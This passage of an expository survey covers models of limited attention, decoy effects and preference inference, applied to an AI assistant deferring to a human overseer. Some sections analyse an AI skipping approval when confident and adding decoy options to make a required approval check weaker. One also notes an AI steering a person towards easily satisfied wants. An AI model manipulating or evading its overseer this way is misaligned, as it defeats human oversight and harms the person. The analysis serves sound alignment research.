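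If there are at least three options, menus of two are enough. Write d(a, b) for the default's share when only a and b are available. Then

γ(a) = 1 − √[d(a, b) × d(a, c) / d(b, c)],

because the chances of missing b and c cancel.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice probabilities uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also prove that theirs is the only model in which the effect of removing an option is asymmetric and independent of the menu. Asymmetric means that if removing A changes B's share, removing B doesn't change A's. An analyst can test the model by checking these two properties.

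The model doesn't recover utility differences, though, because Alice misses A just as often whether it is slightly or vastly better than B. Her error rate measures how visible the options are, whereas under Luce's formula it would measure how strongly she prefers A.

Differences in visibility can make a fixed ranking look like a cycle. Suppose a person prefers a to b and b to c, and notices a 44% of the time, b 50% and c 90%. When offered two options at a time, she chooses a more often than b (44% against 28%) and b more often than c (50% against 45%), but c more often than a (50% against 44%).

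Duplicates can have the opposite effect from the one Debreu described, as Manzini and Mariotti explain in the 2012 version of their paper. Suppose Alice prefers any bus to the train, doesn't care about colour, and notices each option independently half the time. If the options are a blue bus and a train, she takes the bus 50% of the time and the train 25%. Adding a red bus gives her a second chance to notice a bus. The train's share falls to 12.5% and the blue bus's to 37.5%, so the odds of the blue bus against the train rise from 2:1 to 3:1.

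### What the ranking depends on

Recovering the ranking depends largely on the default option of booking nothing. Suppose Alice had to book a hotel and kept looking until she noticed at least one. With both hotels available, she would choose A 32% of the time and B 68%, and with only one available she would always take it. The same frequencies would arise if she preferred B, noticed it 65% of the time and noticed A 90% of the time.

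Inferring the ranking from choices also depends on the assumption that attention probabilities stay the same across menus. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if these probabilities could change freely with the menu, every ranking would fit any data in which each option has some chance of being chosen.

Even with a default and constant attention, the same choices have a second explanation. Manzini and Mariotti note that their model is also a random utility model. Alice may notice both hotels every time but be in the mood for A only 30% of the time, and otherwise prefer no booking to A. Suppose Rob books A by mistake after she has asked for B. She will be pleased if she had overlooked A, but annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it. Rob can't tell from her choice frequencies which reaction to expect.

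Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, replace constant, independent attention with a much weaker condition. Let μ(T | S) be the probability that the person's consideration set is T when the menu is S. Their condition, *monotonic attention*, is that if option a is on the menu but not in T, then

μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without a).

The condition assumes that consideration sets compete for attention, so removing one never makes any of the others less likely. Attention filters and Manzini and Mariotti's rule both satisfy it.

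Suppose a person chooses a less often when b is removed from the menu. Under monotonic attention, each consideration set without b is at least as likely after the removal as before, so she must choose a from those sets at least as often. The lost choices of a must therefore have come from sets that contained b. She sometimes chose a while considering b, so she prefers a to b. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that, under monotonic attention, choices reveal only the preferences found this way and those that follow from them by transitivity.

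In any random utility model, removing one option never lowers another's share. Choices that fit such a model, including those in the example of hotels A and B, therefore reveal no preferences if we assume only monotonic attention. Alice might prefer B but never notice both hotels at once, seeing only A 30% of the time, only B 63% of the time and neither 7% of the time. Monotonic attention allows this, so the conclusion that she prefers A depends on assuming independent attention.

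Stronger assumptions can make a researcher confident in a wrong answer. Cattaneo and colleagues imagine an online shopper who prefers c to a and a to b. She uses two search engines and several devices, which show her different numbers of results.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

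These choices fit *logit attention*, a model that gives every possible consideration set a weight. The probability that she considers a particular set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that can be formed from the menu. An analyst who assumed logit attention would infer the ranking a, b, c, even though c is her favourite. An analyst who assumed monotonic attention would correctly infer that she prefers a to b, because a's share falls from 50% to 15% when b is removed, but could infer nothing about c.

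Monotonic attention can fail to identify the option a person likes best. Cattaneo and colleagues simulated a person who ranks five options and tends to notice many of them at once. Even with unlimited data, the condition would reveal the order of the lower four options but not where the best one ranks.

An analyst can learn more by assuming that people often notice both options in a pair. Cattaneo and colleagues infer that a person prefers a if she chooses it from a pair more than a fraction φ of the time, where φ is at least one half. The inference is valid if she notices both options at least (1 − φ)/φ times as often as she notices either one alone.

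Alice notices both hotels A and B 27% of the time and only B 63% of the time, so φ must be at least 0.7. When she books a hotel, she chooses B 68% of the time, which is just too little to support an inference. An analyst who assumed that she notices both hotels at least as often as either one alone would use φ = 0.5 and wrongly conclude that she prefers B.

### When tastes also vary

People may differ in what they like and what they notice. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, assume that attention is monotonic among people with the same tastes, and that the mix of tastes is the same for every menu. They allow taste and attention to be related, so people who like hostels may also be more likely to notice them.

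Neither assumption can be tested by itself, but together they rule out some data. If the mix of tastes could change with the menu, it could explain any choices. If attention were unrestricted, any choices could be explained by people noticing only the option they take.

Suppose travellers always choose a hotel over a guesthouse, but all switch to the guesthouse when a hostel is added. By monotonic attention, they all noticed the hostel, since otherwise some of them would have chosen the guesthouse before the hostel was added. They still chose the guesthouse, so they all prefer it to the hostel. By the same reasoning, if they always choose the hotel over a campsite but all switch to the campsite when the hostel is added, they all prefer the campsite to the hostel too.

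When the travellers can choose among the guesthouse, the campsite and the hostel, anyone who takes the hostel must have noticed nothing else. By monotonic attention, some travellers should then also take the hostel when the guesthouse is the only alternative. If some take it from the menu of three but nobody takes it from the menu of two, at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Attention that responds to prices

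All these methods need choices from different menus, which an analyst often can't get. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) instead uses changes in the options' characteristics, such as price. If people consider every option, a small rise in the price of option i changes the demand for option j by as much as the same rise in j's price changes the demand for i. This symmetry fails if a change in price also affects which options people consider.

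Imagine retirees who keep their current insurance plan unless something prompts them to look at a rival plan. At present, 40% look, and half of those switch. If the price of the current plan rises by $10, 44% look and 55% of those switch, so the rival's share rises from 20% to 24.2%.

If the rival's price rises by $10 instead, 40% still look, but only 45% of them switch, so the current plan gains 2 points. Under full consideration, the two gains would be equal. The 2.2-point gap comes from the extra 4% of retirees who look, 55% of whom switch.

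In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) tested the method in a laboratory experiment and recovered both preferences and consideration probabilities from final choices alone. They also applied it to hotel choices on Expedia and to Medicare drug insurance. But the method detects inattention only if inattention depends on the characteristics that change. If 40% of retirees compared plans regardless of prices, the demand responses would be symmetric, and the other 60% would be indistinguishable from people who had compared the plans and preferred their own.

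### An experiment on attention

Aguiar and colleagues found that random utility fitted both easy and hard choices but implied different tastes in each. They used the same experiment to test models of attention. The options were five lotteries, such as an even chance of 50 tokens or nothing. Participants could also take a default of 12 tokens for certain.

To learn each prize in a lottery, participants had to add up two-digit numbers, and the difficulty level determined how many. The default option came first, was already selected and required no arithmetic. Each participant chose from the same menu at all three levels, starting with the hardest.

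The table gives results for two models of attention. Both allowed tastes to vary and assumed that participants maximised expected utility over the options they considered. A low p-value is evidence against a model. The last column is an estimate of how many participants missed a better option because they didn't consider it.

| Difficulty | p-value, independent attention | p-value, logit attention | Choosing a worse option |
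|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.41 | 4% |
| Medium | – | 0.48 | 17% |
| High | 0.27 | 0.70 | 24% |

Manzini and Mariotti's independent attention rule did well only when choices were hardest. Aguiar and colleagues didn't test it separately at medium difficulty, because it is a special case of random utility, which they had already rejected there. That rejection was fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.09. Logit attention, in which noticing one option can make noticing another more or less likely, was not rejected at any level of difficulty.

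Comparing the levels gives stronger evidence for limited attention. A single distribution of tastes fitted all three under logit attention (p = 0.66), but under random utility the p-value for stable tastes was below 0.002. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), reports the same contrast.

The estimates in the last column depend on logit attention and a specific formula for risk aversion. Because everyone started with the hardest level, practice may also explain part of the improvement. Participants did choose the default more often when the sums were longer, as one would expect if they had given up on working out the lotteries.

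### Attention that follows expectations

People sometimes ignore options deliberately, not just by accident. An employer may skip an interview because the candidate seems unlikely to be the best. Models of *rational inattention* treat this as a decision to learn more about the options only as long as the information seems worth the effort.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that such a person's choices follow a generalised logistic model that depends on prior beliefs as well as on the true payoffs. For an overseer deciding whether to approve an action of utility U, the formula becomes

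π(U) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q) × e^(−U/λ)).

Here λ is the cost of information, and q is the probability she assigns, before looking at a particular proposal, to approving it. If q is one half, this is ordinary logistic noise with β = λ. A higher q makes her more likely to approve every action, good or bad.

Her expectations determine q. Suppose a proposal is worth either +1 or −1, and she thinks it is good with probability p. Her best choice is

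q = (p(k + 1) − 1)/(k − 1), where k = e^(1/λ),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. The table uses k = 9, which means λ is about 0.46. The last column assumes that the AI shares her expectations, so that G = p and L = 1 − p.

| Her probability that the action is good | Good actions refused | Bad actions approved | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 44% | 0.10 |
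| 90% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

At 90% she approves everything without looking, because checking is no longer worth the effort. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* derives consideration sets from this kind of reasoning. In simple settings, a person considers only the options whose expected utility, adjusted for the effort of paying attention, is above a cutoff.

If the AI and the overseer have the same expectations, Δ can't be negative. The overseer could approve everything or refuse everything without paying attention, so she makes the effort only if she expects it to improve her decisions.

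This protection disappears when the AI and the overseer have different expectations. Suppose the AI has usually been right, so the overseer thinks its next proposal has a 90% chance of being good. This time the AI thinks the chance is only 50%. An attentive overseer would be worth 0.5 to it, but this one trusts the AI and approves without looking, so Δ is 0 in an unusual case where the AI needs her judgement.

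Too little trust can make Δ negative. If she thinks only 20% of proposals are good, she refuses 44% of the good ones and approves 1.6% of the bad ones. For an AI that is 80% sure of its proposal, Δ is then 0.984 × 0.2 − 0.4375 × 0.8, or about −0.15.

Expectations can also distort what the AI infers from her approvals. In the second row of the table, she approves 44% of the actions that leave her worse off by 1. An AI that assumed ordinary logistic noise with β = λ would conclude that these actions leave her worse off by only about 0.11.

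### When the overseer doesn't respond

An overseer who misses a proposal gives no answer, so the AI needs a rule for what to do without one. Suppose she notices each proposal with probability g, whether it is good or bad, and correctly judges every proposal she notices. Suppose also that G is greater than L, so the AI would act if it couldn't ask.

If silence lets the AI continue, every good action goes ahead and she stops a fraction g of the harm. Deferring is worth G − (1 − g)L. Acting without asking is worth G − L, so

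Δ = gL.

This is never negative, however inattentive she is. Her only interventions are correct refusals.

If silence stops the AI, no bad action goes ahead, but the AI loses a fraction 1 − g of the good it could have done. Deferring is worth gG, and

Δ = L − (1 − g)G.

This is positive only if g is greater than 1 − L/G. In the original hotel example, where G = 18 and L = 8, Alice has to notice more than about 56% of Rob's questions. In the example where Rob is 90% confident, with G = 40.5 and L = 0.5, she has to notice more than about 98.8% of them.

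| Alice notices 90% of questions | Δ if silence means continue | Δ if silence means stop |
|---|---|---|
| G = 18, L = 8 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| G = 40.5, L = 0.5 | 0.45 | −3.55 |

The two values of Δ differ by (1 − g)(G − L), the chance that she misses the question times the value of acting anyway. If L were greater than G, the AI would calculate that stopping is the better response to silence.

Rob should record silence separately from an answer. If silence counts as permission to continue and Rob logs only that a booking went ahead, Rob can't tell whether Alice checked the booking or never saw it. If silence is recorded separately, its frequency gives 1 − g directly, just as attention can be calculated from the default's share in Manzini and Mariotti's model.

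The rule for silence also affects how hard Rob should try to get Alice's attention. Suppose a reminder would raise g from 90% to 99% in the confident case. If silence means continue, the reminder adds only 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 to Δ. If silence means stop, it adds 0.09 × 40.5 = 3.6, enough to make Δ positive. If sending the reminder itself lowered the expected payoff by 0.07, Rob would send it only under the second rule.

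All these values rely on Rob's own estimates of G and L. Suppose Rob is confident but wrong, and the hotel would leave Alice 50 worse off. She notices 60% of questions. If silence means continue, Rob asks, and she loses 20 on average because the booking goes ahead whenever she misses the question. If silence means stop, she is protected from any loss, but only if Rob has to ask. If Rob is free to choose, it calculates a Δ of −15.7 under that rule and books without asking, and she loses the full 50.

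## Choices that depend on what else is on offer

Even an overseer who reads every proposal may judge a proposal differently depending on what appears beside it. *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* (Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid, 2014) describes a 1992 experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a microwave oven. Some people chose between a cheap Emerson and a better Panasonic. Others could also choose a second Panasonic, which cost more than the first and was a worse buy.

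| Menu | Emerson | Panasonic | Dearer Panasonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ovens | 57% | 43% | – |
| Three ovens | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The more expensive Panasonic is a *decoy*, an option that makes a similar but better one more popular. Real shoppers respond to decoys too. In a British grocery store, 19% of customers chose a local brand of baked beans over Heinz, and 33% chose it once a more expensive version of the local brand was also available.

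These figures break the rule that holds in every random utility model, that adding an option never raises another's share.

Choices are *menu-dependent* in this sense when no single set of utilities can explain them, even allowing for errors that don't depend on the menu. This makes it hard for an AI to infer a person's values from their choices, because the Panasonic seems worth less than the Emerson on one menu and more on the other.

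### Elimination by aspects

Some menu effects are compatible with random utility. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which people choosing a soft drink want a cola half the time, nearly always prefer Pepsi to Coke, and usually prefer 7-Up to Sprite.

| Menu | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up | Sprite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 49% | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| Without Pepsi | – | 50% | 45% | 5% |
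| Without Pepsi, by Luce's formula | – | 2% | 88% | 10% |

When Pepsi is unavailable, its buyers switch to Coke. Luce's formula predicts that most of them will switch to 7-Up, the same error as in the example of the red and blue buses.

Tversky proposed a model of this kind of choice in 1972, called *elimination by aspects*. Each option has a set of aspects, such as being a cola or being cheap, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, and rules out every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left, skipping any aspect that all the remaining options share. If she picks "cola" first, she rules out 7-Up and Sprite, leaving only Coke and Pepsi.

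Elimination by aspects is still a random utility model. Suppose the person drew the whole order of aspects before she saw the menu. That order would give her a complete ranking of the drinks, and she would take the highest-ranked one available. Her choice probabilities would be the same, because skipping an irrelevant aspect doesn't change the relative chances of the others. The model can explain why similar options take customers from each other, but because it is a random utility model, it can't explain the effect of a decoy.

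### Utilities that fit any choices

An obvious way to allow for decoys is to let the utility of an option depend on the menu. Write u(x, A) for the utility of x on menu A, and keep Luce's formula otherwise. Now set

u(x, A) = β ln P(x | A).

The exponential of u(x, A)/β is then P(x | A). These probabilities add up to 1 over the menu, so the formula returns them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues credit this *universal logit* model to McFadden. It fits any data in which every option has some chance of being chosen.

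A model that can fit any pattern of choices can't predict what someone will choose from a new menu. Even if Rob has seen Alice choose from every pair of lodgings, the utilities on the menu of three could still take any values.

The utilities are not unique even on a menu that Rob has seen. For the ovens, the formula raises the Panasonic's utility by 0.33β when the decoy appears and lowers the Emerson's by 0.75β. Adding a constant to all three utilities on the larger menu would fit the choices equally well. The data determine only the 1.08β change in the gap between the two ovens' utilities, so Rob can't tell from them whether the decoy made the Panasonic more attractive or the Emerson less so.

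Zhang and colleagues restrict the model by splitting u(x, A) into what x is worth alone, the effect on x of each other option, the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. If only the effects of single options matter, choices from menus of two and three are enough to predict choices from every larger menu. In data on shopping trips around San Francisco, a version that stopped at pairs had a misfit of 1.534, compared with 1.533 for a version with no limit and 1.728 for Luce's formula.

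That is encouraging for prediction. It doesn't tell an AI which menu brings out what the person really wants.

### Restrictions that recover preferences

Economists have proposed tighter models that do separate preferences from menu effects. Each recovers something different and needs different data.

*Nested logit* puts similar options in groups, such as hotels and guesthouses, and lets the errors within a group be alike. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how alike they are. A group's share is proportional to

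(Σ exp(u(x)/(λβ)))^λ,

where the sum runs over the options in the group that are on the menu. Within the group, x has a share proportional to exp(u(x)/(λβ)). If λ = 1, this is Luce's formula.

Suppose Alice picks hotel A over a guesthouse 73% of the time, hotel B over the same guesthouse 62% of the time, and hotel A over hotel B 88% of the time. For two options from different groups, λ cancels, so the first two percentages imply that A is better than the guesthouse by β and B is better than it by 0.5β. A is therefore better than B by 0.5β. The log odds of her choosing A over B are 2, so λ = 0.5/2 = 0.25. Luce's formula, applied to the two hotels alone, would give a difference of 2β, which is four times too high. Errors that affect both hotels equally cancel when Alice compares them, so a small difference decides most of her choices.

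If the two hotels were equally good, Rob could not infer λ from choices between pairs of options. He would need to see choices from a menu with both hotels and the guesthouse. He also has to know which options are grouped together. Nested logit is a random utility model, so it can't produce a decoy effect.

The perception-adjusted Luce model of Echenique and colleagues allows choices to depend on what else is on offer. A person looks at the options in a fixed order, perhaps starting with the most familiar. Alice, for example, might look at the hotel, then the guesthouse, then the hostel. She takes each option with a probability given by Luce's formula, in which taking nothing may also have a weight, and otherwise moves on to the next. If she gets to the end of the list, she takes nothing.

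| Menu | Hotel | Guesthouse | Hostel | No booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and guesthouse | 40% | 36% | – | 24% |
| All three | 20% | 24% | 28% | 28% |

On the first menu, the hotel seems better than the guesthouse. But adding the hostel lowers the odds that Alice picks the hotel over the guesthouse from 1.11 to 0.83. In this model, this drop shows that she looks at the hotel first. With the hostel also on offer, she is less likely to take the hotel, so she goes on to consider the guesthouse more often.

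Rob can now correct for the order. Alice reaches the guesthouse on 60% of occasions and takes it on 36%, so she takes it 60% of the times she looks at it. She takes the hotel 40% of the times she looks at it. The weights of the guesthouse and the hotel are therefore in the ratio 3 to 2, and the guesthouse is better by 0.41β. The second row gives the same ratio, since she takes the guesthouse 30% of the times she looks at it (24/80) and the hotel 20%.

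A decoy works the same way. If the first option is popular enough, the second gains more from the extra chances than it loses to the new competitor. Taken at face value, though, the microwave figures are too extreme for this model. The odds of the Panasonic against the Emerson rose by a factor of 2.9, but from a split of 57 to 43 the model allows at most 1/0.43, or 2.3. Sampling error might explain the difference.

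Echenique and colleagues prove that the order is unique and that the weights are unique up to a common multiple. They recover the order from choices on menus of two and three options. Their proof assumes an unlimited supply of options, so that every pair has a suitable third option to test it with.

Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, suppose instead that some options on the menu may be unavailable, as when a hotel is full. Each set of available options, including the empty set, has a weight that determines its probability as in logit attention. The person takes the best available option, or nothing if none is available.

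Suppose Alice books the hotel 30% of the time, the guesthouse 20% and nothing 50%. When a hostel becomes available, she books the hotel 45% of the time, the guesthouse 25%, the hostel 5% and nothing 25%. She now books both the hotel and the guesthouse more often. Brady and Rehbeck point out that this is impossible in the perception-adjusted model.

We can recover her ranking by comparing how often she books each option with how often she books nothing. The odds that she books the hotel rather than nothing rise from 0.6 to 1.8 when the hostel is added, which shows that she prefers the hotel to the hostel. These odds equal the total weight of the sets in which the hotel is the best option, divided by the weight of the empty set. Adding an option worse than the hotel creates more of these sets and so raises the odds, while adding a better one leaves the odds unchanged. We can calculate the weights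 from how often she books nothing on each menu.

| Model | What the choices reveal | Menus needed | Allows decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit with known groups | Utility differences in units of β, and λ | Pairs within and between groups, or a menu of three if the pair is evenly matched | No |
| Perception-adjusted Luce | Utility differences in units of β, and the order of looking | Menus of two and three | Yes |
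| Brady and Rehbeck | The ranking, and the relative weight of each available set | Every menu, including how often she takes nothing | Yes |

If no more than two options are ever available at once, Brady and Rehbeck's model needs only menus of one and two.

Some data fit one model but not another, which helps to choose between them. In Brady and Rehbeck's model, a longer menu always makes it less likely that the person takes nothing, so the model fails for people who put off deciding when the menu gets long. But the same decoy effect can have several explanations. *The Focal Luce Model* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives extra weight to options that stand out on a particular menu, and its utilities can also be recovered from choice frequencies. An AI that attributes the effect to the wrong cause may recover the wrong utilities.

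### When the AI is wrong about the options

All of these methods assume that the AI knows which options a person is choosing from, but when it observes ordinary behaviour it usually has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she overlooked a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

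Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option on either list. They leave out cases where the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot would then detect its mistake.

Simulations tested five kinds of mistake a robot can make about the list of paths a person is choosing from, with 24 trials of each. The robot had to cross a grid with patches of lava, without knowing how much the person minded lava or long journeys. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The robot then inferred the person's values from that demonstration, using a Boltzmann model and its own list, and planned a path. *Regret* is how much worse the robot's path was, by the person's true values, than the path it would have planned with the correct list.

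| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret | Typical effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | Too high |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 | Too low |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 | Too high |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 | Too low |
| No | Does both | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

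In every row the median regret was zero, so most mistakes didn't matter. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with large regret, the highest being 24.7.

Swapping the two lists turns the kind of mistake in the first row into the kind in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. This gives little reassurance about a real AI, whose mistakes may all go in the same direction.

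The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose Alice dislikes walking and the only rooms left are 30 and 40 minutes from the station, so she takes the one at 30 minutes. Before she chooses, Rob thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike walking, and that in either case a ten-minute difference matters to her by β.

| Walks that Rob thinks were on offer | Probability that Alice likes walking |
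|---|---|
| 30 and 40 minutes (correct) | 27% |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes | 73% |
| 10, 20 and 30 minutes | 88% |

In the last row, Rob thinks she turned down two shorter walks for the longest one available. More data of the same kind would make Rob more certain of the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of a long list. In the walking example this reduces the damage, but Rob still gets the wrong answer. A long list is safest when the person could have chosen the best option on it. The same weakness appears in their most realistic case, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot's list included that path, and the result was a regret of 0.67.

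The problem can arise even with an off switch, which offers only two options, because Alice and Rob may disagree about what the second one is. Suppose the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and she thinks that if she refuses it, Rob will propose something worth 15. She refuses, and Rob shuts down. Rob will take her refusal as evidence that U is negative, when she refused only because she expected a better offer.

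### When the AI chooses what to show

Many assistants show alternatives beside a proposal, and the assistant usually chooses which alternatives to show. If Rob shows Alice a hotel beside one that is more expensive and slightly worse, she may approve the first hotel more often, whether or not it is good for her.

Suppose that, without the decoy, she refuses 10% of good proposals and approves 10% of bad ones. With the decoy, she refuses 2% of the good ones but approves 40% of the bad ones. The two-rate formula gives Rob's override value in the original hotel example and in the one where Rob is 90% confident.

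| | Δ without the decoy | Δ with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| G = 18, L = 8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| G = 40.5, L = 0.5 | −3.6 | −0.5 |

In the first row, Rob does better by showing the hotel alone, because Alice's judgement is useful. In the second row, Rob would rather not ask. If a rule forces Rob to ask, it can recover most of the expected loss from asking by adding the decoy. So if a designer requires approval but lets the AI arrange the menu, a confident AI has a reason to weaken the check. If Rob's confidence is misplaced and the hotel is bad for Alice, the decoy raises the chance that it gets booked from 10% to 40%.

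The AI's control over menus also affects what it can learn. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) describes a food-delivery app whose users are half sushi lovers and half pizza lovers. An expensive new sushi restaurant joins, and nobody orders from it. The app shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The old sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders from users who see the new one and 10% of the orders from users who don't. The new restaurant didn't change anyone's choice, but the data look like a large decoy effect because the app showed it mostly to people who already preferred sushi.

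Wang proves that if the menus people see can depend on their tastes, perfectly rational people could produce any choice data. To prove this, suppose that everyone ranks the option they chose from their menu above everything else. Then nobody has made a mistake, and the data fit. The experiments on ovens and beans are therefore evidence of real decoy effects only if the people who saw each menu had similar tastes. The San Francisco data have the same problem if travellers with different tastes also had different travel options.

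Such data still contain some information. Across both menus in Wang's example, half of all users chose the old sushi restaurant over the pizzeria. The share who would choose it if everyone saw the shorter menu must therefore be 50%. If everyone saw the longer menu, the share must be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who chose it without seeing the new restaurant might have preferred the new one. The AI can calculate these bounds only if it records which menu each person saw. Azrieli and Rehbeck, in *Marginal stochastic choice*, show that random utility has no testable implications if the record has only the overall frequencies of menus and of choices.

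An AI that knows a decoy has changed Alice's answer still has to decide which answer to trust. The same question arises with the ratings used to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled view of a difficult question and form one from whatever the context brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend on whose ratings count, but this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a view formed on the spot can reflect considerations the person cares about.

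### Any behaviour fits any values

Choosing between Alice's two answers requires a view about which one is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't get that view from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of her skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows what she would do in every situation.

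Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Knowing everything Alice would do therefore doesn't rule out any possibility about what she values. The table gives four interpretations of the same behaviour and what each implies when she refuses a booking.

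| Reading | What Alice values | How she chooses | What her refusal shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Good trips | Well, with some mistakes | The booking is probably bad for her |
| Anti-rational | Bad trips | Badly, with some lapses into good choices | The booking is probably good for her |
| Perfectly rational | Doing exactly what she does | Without error | The booking is bad for her |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habits | Nothing |

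The readings have opposite implications for whether Rob should defer. If Alice is perfectly rational, deferring is always a best choice, but if she is anti-rational, Rob should do the opposite of what she says.

Most people would dismiss the last three readings as far-fetched, and scientists have a standard way to rule out far-fetched explanations, which is to prefer simple ones. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

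1. Any planner and reward function together generate the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The perfectly rational and indifferent readings take only a few extra lines of code once a program for the behaviour exists. They are therefore among the simplest explanations possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and also takes very little code. The anti-rational reading is therefore about as simple as the ordinary one.
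4. The ordinary reading is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

The first three steps are theorems, provided that operations such as reversing a sign are short to write in the chosen programming language. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need, and how often people disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier judgements, about what counts as irrational.

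Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent reading runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't help either. A program could divide the complexity between the two in any proportion by using the indifferent reading in some situations and the perfectly rational one in the rest.

### Replies to the theorem

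The fourth step is the easiest to attack. People are complicated, but so is their behaviour, and the shortest program that produces that behaviour might work by representing what they want and how they pursue it. The ordinary reading would then be as simple as any other. But this would require a short program that can identify from the behaviour which actions are mistakes, and nobody has found one.

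A second reply concerns the word "about" in the third step. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of code usually halves an explanation's probability. If reversing the signs took ten bits, the anti-rational reading would be about a thousand times less likely than the ordinary one. But a program that picks the worst option is at least as short as one that picks the best, so which reading needs the extra bits may depend on arbitrary features of the programming language.

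Simplicity serves physics well, even though a law that just listed every event would also explain everything that ever happens. One could therefore object that the argument proves too much, but physicists and Rob need explanations for different purposes. Physicists mainly want predictions, and Rob can predict Alice perfectly well under any of the four readings. Rob also needs the right division into values and errors, because it will act on the values and correct for the errors.

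The theorem also treats Alice as a black box. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his are stronger. She makes the same decision in both cases but reaches it by different steps. Evidence about those steps could therefore help an observer infer what she wants, but interpreting it takes further assumptions.

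The most important reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI needs such assumptions too. They call these *normative assumptions* because behaviour alone can't establish them. All the noise models in this field contain some. For example, Luce's model with u = β log v includes the assumption that people more often choose what is better for them, which excludes the anti-rational reading.

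Even an assumption that strong may not settle whether a decoy misleads a person or changes what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her own choices serve those values badly. Suppose Rob shows Alice the decoy and she approves a hotel she would otherwise have refused. If her values are the same on both menus, the decoy led her into a mistake and Rob has overridden them. If she values the hotel more when a worse one is beside it, she chose well both times and Rob has done nothing wrong. The two accounts predict the same choices from every menu. An AI that thinks the second account might be true could even calculate that it serves her best by steering her towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

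## How errors in the noise model carry over into inferred values

Since behaviour alone can't show how a person's errors arise, an AI has to assume a noise model, and any model simple enough to use will be partly wrong. If small mistakes in the model led only to small mistakes about values, better psychology would steadily improve the AI's picture of what people want. But if a tiny mistake could make that picture drastically wrong, no realistic amount of psychology would be enough. Some theorems support the first possibility and others support the second.

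### What counts as close enough

Suppose a person's true reward function is R*, and g is the rule that turns it into behaviour. The AI assumes a different rule, f. Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R̂ that would have produced the observed behaviour if its model were right:

f(R̂) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when R̂ is certain to be equivalent to R*, using two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R̂ and R* to have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random.

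For a single choice, the weaker standard requires knowing which option is best, while the stricter one requires knowing the utility differences between options up to an unknown scale. The differences matter because a policy that chooses at random is a gamble, and knowing only the order of the options isn't enough to rank gambles.

### What the standard models tolerate

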